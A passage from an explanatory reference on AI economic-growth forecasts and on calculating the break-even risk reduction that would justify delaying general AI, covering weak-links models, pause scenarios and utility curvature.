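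In the examples, people also stay in their old jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar production function but let the freed workers and equipment move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Suppose that AI takes over three quarters of tasks and σ is one third. Output doubles if none of the freed workers and equipment move, and rises eightfold if all of them do. An eightfold rise would allow about eight years of growth at 30%, even if growth then returned to normal. Many workers could not move that easily. A translator, for example, would need years of training to become an electrician.

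The value of σ is in dispute. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies, in which the elasticity between capital and labour averages 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for σ because the estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from another study and regard values near one third as pessimistic.

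Computers are good evidence for weak links. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income paid to computers and related equipment has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. The share fell because computers became so cheap, as the model predicts when σ is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that earlier technologies such as electricity did not change the long-run growth rate, but they argue that AI could, because it would make labour something that investment can increase.

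### Two simulations with weak links

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, letting AI automate research as well as production. Labour can move between tasks in these runs.

If automation continues as it has in US private business since 1950, with machines improving at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, growth would rise from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13% higher than at constant growth. Whether machines will eventually be able to do every task would make no visible difference for about 75 years, because so many weak links would remain until then.

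If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060. But if 3% of tasks always need people, income stays finite and growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks.

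These paths begin in 2020, and an economy growing at 2% or 3% in 2026 is not on the computer-industry path. Someone who expects that sort of acceleration to start later should also shift every date in the simulation later.

In their model, Jones and Tonetti combine the effect of research, the spread of automation and the reinvestment of output in one number, Φ (phi). Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

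The private-business figure is close to the threshold and depends on a rough measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over at different dates, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their private-business simulation starts with 1.7% of the tasks still done by people being automated each year. A rate of 1.75% would reach the threshold in their approximate formula for Φ.

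Crossing it by a little would hardly affect anyone alive today, though. In a simplified version of the model, the time until growth explodes is

1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

With Φ at 1.05 and growth at 2%, the model takes 1,000 years to explode. With the computer-industry values, it takes 23 years, and in the full simulation weak links delay the explosion to about 40 years. A delay calculation therefore needs the path of growth over the next few decades, and knowing whether the model eventually explodes does little to establish that path.

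Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and the fast path has already changed. In Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% by 2040 if computer-like progress spreads everywhere. The path based on past automation has barely changed. Jones and Tonetti regard the two paths as extremes and expect a mixture.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

In February, Jones presented an earlier version of the simulation, in which income was only 4% above trend by 2040. Coey (2026) responded in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, which accepts the model as an account of past automation but doubts that it captures what is new about AI.

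The model has a single stock of ideas that raises productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct research at whatever was holding back production, since removing a bottleneck would be very profitable. The model also treats AI research like any other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. Coey would add a stock of digital workers that grows through investment, because slow growth in human labour is the main restraint in the model.

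Coey also questions the numbers taken from history. AI might make it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It might also make people better at the remaining bottleneck tasks. This second point is a fair criticism of the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti allow for human improvement, which they chose by judgement. But Coey does not build the alternative model, and acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

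The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues does treat software research separately, and it produces much faster growth. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The simulation does not show that automation will be that fast, which is the question Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence bears on.

McCluskey, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor in July 2026, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ because McCluskey thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade. Robots could then do many of the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring a building or caring for a patient with dementia. McCluskey also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too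 early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

If McCluskey is right about robots, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce explosive growth. But the evidence is weaker for physical work than for software. McCluskey relies mainly on the increasing length of the computer tasks that AI can complete, and expects the trend to carry over to physical tasks. He goes too far in saying that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. He expects limits on energy to remain, so energy would then be a weak link, and σ would determine how much it held back everything else.

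The disagreement is therefore mostly about when AI will be able to do the last tasks. Jones also says in the abstract of the published essay that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### Reading evidence on the automation of research

The loop might start first in research. Davidson and colleagues note that AI laboratories increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. In the debate hosted by Patel, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over the whole AI research process in 2027. One way to check such expectations would be to measure how often AI agents finish real research tasks without help. In an invented example, an AI company's agents might finish 50% of the research tasks that staff give them, up from 25% six months earlier.

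A doubling that fast would be strong evidence that AI was quickly taking over research work. But staff might have chosen tasks that suited the agents, so the 50% would not mean that AI did half of the company's research. Longer projects also require people to decide which questions to pursue and which results to trust, and experiments need computing power as well as labour.

We can use the weak-links formula to roughly estimate how much those limits could matter. If the 50% really were a share of the cost of all AI research, and agents could do that part in unlimited quantities, research output would rise by about 35% with σ at 0.3 and would double with σ at 0.5, provided nobody moved to other work. Either gain would be large, but far smaller than the gain from the full automation assumed in the six-year simulation.

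Such a success rate would be an even poorer guide to GDP. Faster AI research has little effect on output until it produces better models and other firms use them for paid work. Nobody can measure the bottlenecks in factories, hospitals and building sites from inside an AI laboratory. Success rates could help a forecaster estimate when AI will be able to do all AI research, but estimating the effect on growth requires a model of the rest of the economy.

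### What to record from a growth forecast

A break-even calculation needs a forecast that specifies when faster growth starts, the peak rate, how long the fast growth lasts, and what capability the forecast assumes.

| Forecast | Start | Peak growth | Duration | Capability presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021) | this century | above 30% a year | user must choose | AI that can effectively replace labour |
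| Erdil and Besiroglu | by 2100 | above 30% a year | user must choose | AI that can do most or all work |
| Davidson and colleagues | when software research is automated | infinite within six years | user must choose a limit | full automation of software research, 5% automation elsewhere |
| Jones and Tonetti, past automation | 2020 | 2.5% a year by 2075 | still rising in 2075 | automation at its historical pace |
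| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 2020 | about 10% a year by 2040, later infinite | about 40 years | all machines improve as fast as computers have |
| McCluskey | around 2030 | at least 30% a year by 2040 | user must choose | robots that match people at general work |

The duration of explosive growth deserves as much attention as its peak rate. Growth of 30% a year makes an economy 3.7 times as large after five years and about 190 times as large after twenty. Both count as explosive growth, and many forecasts do not specify how long the growth would last.

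The start date has to be the year growth speeds up, since AI could be capable of most work years before firms have built enough chips and robots to use it widely. Someone who adopts Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation should not enter 30% growth starting in 2027. Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% growth rate is an acceleration of only half a percentage point, because their initial rate is 2.0%.

Whether delaying general AI would sacrifice the forecast growth depends on which capability the forecast assumes. McCluskey's 30% forecast depends on general-purpose robots, so postponing general AI would probably postpone most of that growth. Jones and Tonetti's path based on past automation includes ordinary software and industrial machinery, which firms would keep improving during a delay.

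## Turning a growth forecast into a break-even risk reduction

A one-year delay postpones the benefits of general AI. Suppose general AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Without a delay, output would rise from 100 to 110 after one year and 121 after two. With a one-year delay, it would reach 102 and then about 112. After that, it would grow just as fast but stay about 7% lower than without the delay.

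In this example, launching a year late would cost 1.3 years of present GDP over ten years, while never launching would cost 6.4. Treating the whole benefit as lost would therefore greatly overstate the cost of a one-year delay.

### How far a pause sets growth back

A one-year pause need not set growth back by exactly one year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The company's computing power quadruples every year, even while it holds back more capable models. After waiting a year, it can therefore follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

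If the company went back to using half, it would make up some of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, the last stretch of development takes 18 months at full speed. If quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of research, a company that paused for a year at the start of that stretch would finish only about five months late.

This assumes that investors keep paying for new chips. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that they would not. On this view, recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment, which would be hard to restart once it slowed. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, during which progress would come only from gradual improvements in chips. If a one-year pause set growth back by five years, the ten-year cost in the 10% example would rise from 1.3 to 4.8 years of GDP.

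The danger seems greatest for a pause with no end date, because investors could not know when they would earn a return. With a fixed end date, companies would have a reason to keep building data centres to be ready when development resumed.

Rules that outlast a pause can delay AI revenue more than the pause does. The stock-market model of a pause also projects this revenue. In its central case, governments halt most frontier training for two years from 2028 and then regulate AI so that it improves half as fast as it otherwise would. Revenue is about two years behind the no-pause path in 2030 and about five and a half years behind by 2040, so most of the 2040 lag comes from the regulation. Anyone who expects such rules should use the full lag in the calculation, not just the length of the pause.

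Companies could also slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and expects that progress would still seem fast. Two years at half speed would leave development about one year behind. People would lose slightly less than they would from a one-year stop, because they would get some of the improvements in the meantime.

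### What people keep during a delay

Charlie_Guthmann asks separately about lost growth in GDP and in capabilities, and the two losses could be very different. A pause might stop nearly all progress at the frontier while firms spent years learning to use the models they already had.

The gains in modest forecasts come mostly from that kind of learning. Acemoglu's forecast does not depend on general AI, so a delay would sacrifice little or none of the gain. Higher estimates, such as Aghion and Bunel's, assume that AI also becomes cheaper to use. Better chips and software could keep lowering costs during a delay, although a ban on new frontier models might slow that decline.

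Customers could even benefit at first. According to Gan, one option the AI Futures Project lists is to stop research on more capable models and use all the computing power to serve customers, who normally get 45% of it in Gan's scenario. Gan assumes that the value of the service rises with the square root of its computing power, so the switch would raise that value by about half. The advantage would shrink over time as customers missed out on better models.

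A delay would preserve much less of the gain in an explosive forecast. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, simulates the economy from 2025 to 2045 with two kinds of AI: tools, which can only assist people, and agents, which can replace workers and copy themselves. Average growth is 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. Tools therefore deliver one twentieth of the extra growth (0.2 of 4.0 percentage points).

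That share is probably too low. In Sytsma's model, tools raise output only by making researchers more productive, so the model leaves out the time that AI saves call-centre staff, programmers and other workers. If tools also added Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points, people would still keep only roughly a fifth of the gain during a delay.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives reasons to doubt that narrow AI for science would be a good substitute for general AI, although much of the hope for AI concerns new medicines and materials. Research and development accounted for about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity between 1988 and 2022 (about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points a year). About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing knowledge.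 Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary work.

Economists may underestimate the value of research because ideas spread to firms that did not pay for them. Epoch AI replies that even if research explained all growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output only about half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

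Epoch AI still expects that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But AI would need many abilities to fully automate research. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six require abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling tissue samples and operating laboratory equipment. An AI that could do all 14 could probably do most other jobs too, and delaying general AI would delay it.

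The stock-market model assumes that robotics would have nearly the same economic impact with or without a pause, because existing AI may already be almost intelligent enough to control useful robots. If so, some of the growth in even an explosive forecast could still happen during a pause in frontier training. But robots that could do most physical work would, together with existing models, come close to being general AI. A policy meant to delay general AI would delay only part of it unless the policy also covered these robots.

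### Calculating the break-even

In the simplest calculation, a one-year delay postpones the whole forecast gain, which gives an upper limit on the cost of the delay. Let g be the growth rate with general AI, and suppose growth would otherwise be 2% a year.

1. In the first year, the delayed economy grows by 2% instead of g. Output falls short by (g − 0.02) times present GDP.
2. After that, both economies grow at g, so the shortfall also grows at g.
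3. The shortfalls over ten years add up to

cost in years of present GDP = (g − 0.02) × ((1 + g)^10 − 1) ÷ g.

Multiplying by US GDP per person ($86,000) gives the cost in dollars. Dividing that by the $10 million value of a statistical life (VSL) gives the break-even risk reduction.

If the fast growth lasts exactly ten years, the formula gives the whole loss. In year 11, the economy without the delay returns to 2% growth, while the delayed one has its last fast year and catches up. If fast growth lasts longer, the loss is larger.

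Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.1 points of extra GDP growth a year, so g is 2.1%:

0.001 × (1.021^10 − 1) ÷ 0.021 = 0.011 years of GDP

0.011 × $86,000 = $946 per person

$946 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.0095%, or about 0.01 percentage points.

A one-year delay therefore breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one case in 10,000.

At 30% growth, the same steps give a much larger figure:

0.28 × (1.3^10 − 1) ÷ 0.3 = 11.9 years of GDP

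11.9 × $86,000 = about $1.03 million per person

$1.03 million ÷ $10 million = about 10 percentage points.

Moll and Imas (2026) fall between these extremes. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, they consider growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. Amodei has suggested 10–15%, but they say AI could raise growth that much only if several conditions held at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued spending on the goods that AI makes cheap. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

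| Forecast | Growth with AI | Cost of a one-year delay, in years of GDP | Cost per person | Break-even, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 0.011 | $950 | 0.01 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2.7% | 0.079 | $6,800 | 0.07 |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 0.18 | $15,000 | 0.15 |
| Moll and Imas, middle of range | 4.5% | 0.31 | $26,000 | 0.26 |
| Sytsma, agents | 5.8% | 0.50 | $43,000 | 0.43 |
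| Low end of 10–15% | 10% | 1.3 | $110,000 | 1.1 |
| Korinek and Suh, fast growth | 18% | 3.8 | $324,000 | 3.2 |
| Threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 11.9 | $1.03 million | 10 |

The highest break-even is about 1,100 times the lowest. A delay that lowered the risk by half a percentage point would be worthwhile under the first five forecasts but not under the last three. The break-even rises faster than the growth rate because the losses compound. Tripling growth from 10% to 30% raises the break-even more than ninefold.

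These figures assume that existing AI adds nothing to growth during the delay. Replacing the 0.02 in the formula with the growth rate that existing AI could sustain corrects for this. If Aghion and Bunel are right about 2.7% growth and existing AI could deliver 2.6%, the break-even falls from 0.07 to 0.01 points. If existing AI could deliver all of the gain Acemoglu forecasts, the break-even for his forecast is zero, and any reduction in risk would justify the delay. The correction hardly matters for explosive forecasts. With 2.7% growth during the delay instead of 2%, the break-even for 30% growth falls only from 10.3 to 10.0 points.

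### How much the other inputs matter

GDP includes investment, which people cannot enjoy until later. Jones therefore compares the value of life with consumption, which was about $56,000 per person in 2023. Using that figure instead of $86,000 would lower all the break-evens by about a third. Halving the VSL to $5 million, which Jones also considers, would double them. Both changes are much smaller than the thousandfold difference between the forecasts.

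Discounting, which gives less weight to later losses, matters most when growth is fast. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the break-even risk reduction falls from 10.3 to 5.9 points for 30% growth and from 0.0095 to 0.006 points for Acemoglu's forecast.

The duration of the loss can matter as much as the discount rate. *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026) estimates the value of one year in which US growth per person is 2.1% instead of 2%. The extra growth adds $90 to annual income. Americans are about 40 on average, so the calculation counts the $90 for 25 years, until they retire at 65. That comes to $2,250 per person, or $765 billion for the country, before adding gains in health.

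Losing that $2,250 would make the break-even risk reduction about 0.02 percentage points, twice the figure for Acemoglu's forecast. The growth rate is the same, but here the delayed economy never catches up. This figure is the better one for someone who thinks AI will raise growth by 0.1 percentage points permanently.

### Other estimates of the cost

Sytsma estimates what society would gain if agents could start copying themselves one year earlier. The median is 60% of a year's GDP, counting output until 2045 and discounting it at 8% a year. The middle 90% of simulations range from 20% to 380%. If delaying by a year loses as much as accelerating by a year gains, the break-even risk reduction is about 0.5 percentage points, with a range of 0.2 to 3.3.

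The median is close to the 0.43 points in the table, but it includes growth that would happen without AI, because Sytsma adds up the whole difference between each year's output and the next. Ordinary growth of 2% would account for roughly 20% of a year's GDP, a third of the median estimate. Removing that growth lowers the break-even risk reduction to a little over 0.3 points.

Sytsma also estimates the cost of having only tools until 2045. To make up for the lost output, the tools would need other benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP, depending on how much society dislikes economic risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, that equals a fall in risk of about 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Waiting up to 20 years costs only a few times as much as waiting one year because most of the gains from agents come late and Sytsma discounts them heavily. If agents' growth advantage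 continues after 2045, the cost rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP, equal to a fall in risk of about 2 to 7 percentage points.

Gan measures how much value an AI company's customers lose when the company shifts to safety research. In the version of one policy with the smallest loss, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research before returning to its original development schedule, and customers lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is fairly small because the company's computing power grows so quickly that most of the five-year value comes late. In a stricter version, the company puts all the computing power it can spare into safety research, and customers lose 13%, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

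Gan's percentages do not fit directly into the break-even formula, because they describe one company's services and not the whole economy. But they show a loss that the formula omits. In the formula, people can keep using existing AI during a delay, while Gan's policies take computing power away from it. If many firms relied on those services, growth could fall below 2% during the delay.

The same approach can help decide how long a pause should last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that even five years might not be enough, and recommends that world leaders weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths. If general AI would bring 10% growth, the break-even risk reduction for a five-year delay is about 4.1 percentage points over ten years, compared with 1.1 for the first year alone.

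The additional four years must therefore remove about 3 points by themselves. Suppose the first year would lower the risk by 4 points and the next four by only half a point. The five-year delay would pass the test as a whole, since it would remove 4.5 points. But the last four years would remove far less than the 3 or so points needed to justify them, so it would be better to stop after one year.

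### Where the method fails

If 30% growth lasts for twenty years instead of ten, the calculation gives

0.28 × (1.3^20 − 1) ÷ 0.3 = 176 years of GDP,

or about $15.2 million per person. The break-even is 152 percentage points. No delay can lower a probability by more than 100 points, so the formula would favour launching now even if that were certain to kill everyone and waiting a year would make AI perfectly safe. This is absurd, because nobody would be alive to receive the extra $15.2 million.

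This is partly because the formula values a dollar the same at every income. More than half of the loss falls in the last three years, when GDP per person would be between $9.7 million and $16.3 million. In year 20, the delay would leave people with $12.8 million each instead of $16.3 million. They would hardly notice the difference, but the formula values the missing $3.5 million at more than a third of a life.

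The other cause is that the formula keeps the VSL at $10 million, a figure based on present incomes. By year 19, one year's GDP per person would exceed the value the formula places on a life. Jones notes that fast growth would make people's remaining lives worth more, because they would have more to look forward to.

A catastrophe would destroy future incomes as well as lives. Without a delay, output over the twenty years would total 819 years of present GDP, and a one-year delay would lose 176 of those, or about 22%. If a catastrophe destroyed only the 819 years of output, the break-even would be 22 percentage points instead of 152. This correction is crude because it still values every dollar equally and counts nothing in life except output. But it confirms that the impossible figure of 152 comes from comparing future incomes with lives valued at today's income.

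Discounting does not solve the problem either. A discount rate of 8% a year lowers the twenty-year break-even to 44 percentage points, but the break-even still passes 100 in the 25th year of 30% growth.

Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer people would become before choosing a growth rate. Doubling GDP in 15 years takes only 4.7% annual growth. At 16.6%, the economy would become ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Someone who finds that implausible should not assume 16.6% growth for three decades.

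The same check helps identify which rows of the table are reliable. After ten years, GDP per person would be about $106,000 on Acemoglu's forecast, compared with $105,000 at ordinary growth. A dollar would be worth nearly the same in both cases, so the simple method works well. At 10% growth, GDP per person would reach $223,000, and at 30% almost $1.2 million. Nearly three fifths of the loss in the 30% row falls in the last three years, when people would be at least eight times as rich as Americans are now. The break-even of 10 points is therefore too high, and correcting it requires estimating how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

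## Correcting for the falling value of extra income

An extra $10,000 a year matters far more to someone who earns $20,000 than to someone who earns $2 million. The money calculation counts both gains equally. Economists correct for this by adding up utility, a measure of how well off people are, instead of dollars.

### Curvature and the ceiling on utility

Curvature (γ) is how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3. The standard formula for the utility of a year's consumption c is

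u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ),

or ū + ln c when γ is 1. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones sets this constant using the value of a statistical life. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so if that life is valued at $10 million, each remaining year is worth $250,000. Average consumption in the paper is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. If present consumption is 1, utility today is 6, whatever the value of γ.

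When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds another 0.69 to that 6, without limit. When γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so utility can never rise above 7. Someone with unlimited wealth would be only a sixth better off than an average American is now. When γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5. Any γ above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, which limits how much people can lose by waiting to become rich.

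### How long to run a risky AI

Jones's first model treats AI as something people can run for as long as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by a proportion g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. People should keep running it until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ δ.

Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk of death. Another year of use gives people 10% more consumption. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the risk is an expected loss of 6% of consumption, so they should continue. That multiple rises as people get richer, and once it reaches ten, the expected loss equals the gain and they should stop.

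With γ at 1, the ratio reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. With γ at 2, the ratio reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57%, after 4.5 years and a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, people should stop after 2.4 years.

If the annual risk is 2%, the first year of AI brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%, so people should stop at once under all three values of γ. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the model. When γ is 1, the answer is very sensitive to the risk, since doubling it from 1% to 2% a year changes the answer from forty years of AI to none.

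The model also implies that rich and poor people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose γ is 2 and everyone has the same utility function. For someone with half the average American's consumption, a year of life is worth 2.5 times their annual consumption, and 10% growth would justify an annual risk of up to 4%. For someone with twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 times their annual consumption, and the limit is under 0.8%.

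### Go/no-go cutoffs

Jones's second model has a single launch that either kills everyone immediately or makes growth permanently faster. The go/no-go cutoff is

1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future with AI).

Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year. The effective discount rate is also 2%, made up of 1% for mortality and 1% for impatience after allowing for births. If γ is 2, the future is worth 325 years of present consumption without AI, 342 with 10% growth and 350 with infinite income from the first day. The cutoffs are therefore 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite income.

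| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite income |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These cutoffs assume that AI does nothing for health, and they are much higher if it also lengthens lives.

With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite income raises the cutoff by barely two percentage points. Lowering γ to 1.01 raises it by 30 or more. With γ at exactly 1, infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values above 1.

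### A second model with far lower cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. They assume that such AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to between 5% and 40% if it shares human goals, and kills everyone at once if it does not. Their term "doom" also covers permanent disempowerment, but the figures here are for extinction. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. They prefer a γ of 1.5. One passage gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, apparently by adding a percent sign to the probability 0.0028.

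The two models roughly agree when γ is 1. When γ is 2 and growth is 10%, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff is more than 5,000 times lower than Jones's.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the value of life. Jones sets it to match what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the lowest consumption that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At American incomes, that minimum would cost less than a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 11 times a year's consumption when γ is 1, 430 times when it is 1.5 and 47,000 times when it is 2. Even with γ at 1.5, a year of an American's life would be worth about $17 million, compared with Jones's $250,000.

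If a year of life is worth six times consumption and the rest of the paper's model is unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16% when γ is 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% when γ is 2. The paper is further evidence that curvature matters a great deal, but its lowest cutoffs depend on a value of life that people's behaviour doesn't support.

### The break-even for a year's delay

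Jones does not calculate the loss from a delay. The formulas below are this reference's own extension of the second model. They use the same 2% discount rate and 2% baseline growth, and assume that the risk of launching now is low.

The first step is to value the future if the launch goes well, in years of present consumption:

- γ = 1: (6 + g/0.02) ÷ 0.02
- γ = 2: 350 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The second step is to value the consumption lost to a year's delay, which is a proportion of about g − 0.02 in every later year. When γ is 1, a given percentage loss reduces welfare equally at any income, and the endless series of losses, after discounting, adds up to 50 times the first year's loss. When γ is 2, a given percentage loss matters less as people get richer, so the total is only 1/(0.02 + g) times the first year's loss, or about three times at 30% growth.

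Dividing the loss by the value of the future gives the break-even risk reduction:

- γ = 1: (g − 0.02) ÷ (6 + g/0.02)
- γ = 2: [(g − 0.02) ÷ (0.02 + g)] ÷ [350 − 1/(0.02 + g)]

With 10% growth and γ = 1, the loss from delay is 0.08 × 50 = 4 years of consumption out of 550, so the break-even is 0.73 percentage points. With γ = 2, the loss is 0.67 years out of 342, and the break-even falls to 0.20 points.

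Acemoglu's forecast needs separate treatment because the extra 0.1 points of growth last only ten years. The delayed economy is 0.1% poorer for about ten years and then catches up. With γ at 1, those ten years count as 9.1 after discounting, so the loss is 0.0091 years of consumption out of 350, or 0.0026 points. With γ at 2, they count as 8.2, so the loss is 0.0082 years out of 325, or 0.0025 points.

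| Growth with AI | Break-even in points, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points extra for ten years | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0025 |
| 3.5% a year | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 10% a year | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 30% a year | 1.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Upper limit, however fast growth is | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The growth lasts forever in every row except the first. In the money calculation, permanent 30% growth would eventually have produced a break-even above 100 points. Here the break-even cannot exceed 2 points when γ is 1, because with a 2% discount rate the whole future counts as 50 years, and the delay can waste at most one of them. When γ is 2, people have six sevenths of the highest possible utility during the year of waiting, so they lose at most one seventh of a year out of 50, or 0.29 points.

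A delay that lowered the risk by half a percentage point would not be worthwhile at 10% or 30% growth if γ is 1. If γ is 2, it would be worthwhile at any growth rate.

### How much of the change comes from curvature

The new figures are lower even for Acemoglu's forecast, where people hardly get richer and the falling value of extra income should make little difference. The money method gave 0.0095 points, over three and a half times the new figure. About half of that gap is because the money method uses GDP of $86,000 per person, while Jones uses consumption of $40,000. The rest is because Jones's model values the future at about $14 million per person instead of $10 million, and because the money method did not discount later losses and let them grow with the economy.

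To isolate the effect of curvature on the explosive forecast, suppose that growth runs at 30% for ten years and then returns to 2%, as in the money calculation. The break-even falls from 10 points to 0.53 when γ is 1 and to 0.24 when γ is 2. After allowing for the differences that also affect Acemoglu's row, valuing the future by utility lowers the break-even by a factor of 5 when γ is 1 and 11 when γ is 2.

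When γ is 2, the break-even is almost the same for a ten-year boom (0.24 points) as for a permanent one (0.25 points). People would already be about 20 times as rich after ten years, so further growth could add little to their utility. When γ is 1, duration still matters, and making the boom permanent raises the break-even from 0.53 to 1.33 points.

### Why the forecasts matter less

In the money calculation, the highest break-even was about 1,100 times the lowest. Correcting for the falling value of extra income reduces this ratio to about 500 when γ is 1 and about 100 when γ is 2.

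Comparing 30% growth with Acemoglu's forecast shows the reasons most clearly. A year's delay lowers later income by 28% under 30% growth and by 0.1% under Acemoglu's forecast, a ratio of 280. When γ is 1, the explosive loss also lasts about 5.5 times as long after discounting, which would raise the ratio to more than 1,500. But the future that a catastrophe would destroy is three times as valuable, which lowers the ratio to about 500. When γ is 2, the explosive loss counts for 3.1 years and the modest one for 8.2, because people become rich so quickly under explosive growth. That lowers the ratio to a little over 100, and the slightly more valuable future lowers it to 100.

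Most of the remaining variation in the break-even comes from the low growth forecasts. If γ is 2, tripling growth from 10% to 30% raises the break-even by less than a third, whereas going from Acemoglu's forecast to 3.5% growth raises it more than thirtyfold. For someone deciding whether to support a delay, learning whether AI will add a tenth of a percentage point to growth or several points would therefore be much more useful than learning whether growth will be 10% or 30%.

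The value of a year of life has a moderate effect on the break-even. With the later consumption figure of $56,000 per person, a year of life is worth about 4.5 times consumption instead of six, and the break-even at 30% growth rises to 1.4 points when γ is 1 and 0.32 points when γ is 2. For a country with half of American consumption, the break-even when γ is 2 would be about 0.5 points, twice the American figure.

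The formulas also assume that consumption grows as fast as output from the first day. An economy growing at 30% would probably invest much of its output in chips and robots, so consumption might lag behind output, and people would then lose less from a delay.

### How long a delay is worth

The same method shows how long people should be willing to wait for a given gain in safety. Suppose AI would bring 30% growth and a delay could remove a 1% risk of catastrophe. Waiting would be worthwhile for up to about nine months if γ is 1 and a little over four years if γ is 2.

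Growiec and Prettner consider a larger risk, a 10% chance of extinction. With γ at 1, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they find that removing it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. That loss is measured against the incomes people would have during the boom. In their model, a delay of about eight years causes the same loss because it leaves people permanently behind where they would have been, but nobody would have to live on an eighth of today's income.

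### When the present risk is high

The table assumes a low risk of launching now. A higher risk lowers the break-even, because people are less likely to survive to enjoy AI's benefits and more likely to gain a year of life by waiting. If p is the present risk,

break-even = [(1 − p) × cost of the delay − 6p] ÷ value of the future.

At 10% growth with γ at 1, the delay loses 4 in value and the future is worth 550. If the present risk is 20%, the break-even is (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6) ÷ 550, where 6 is the value of the extra year. This gives 0.36 points, half the figure in the table. At a present risk of 40%, both terms in the numerator equal 2.4, so the break-even is zero. Above 40%, waiting a year is better than launching now even if the risk stays the same.

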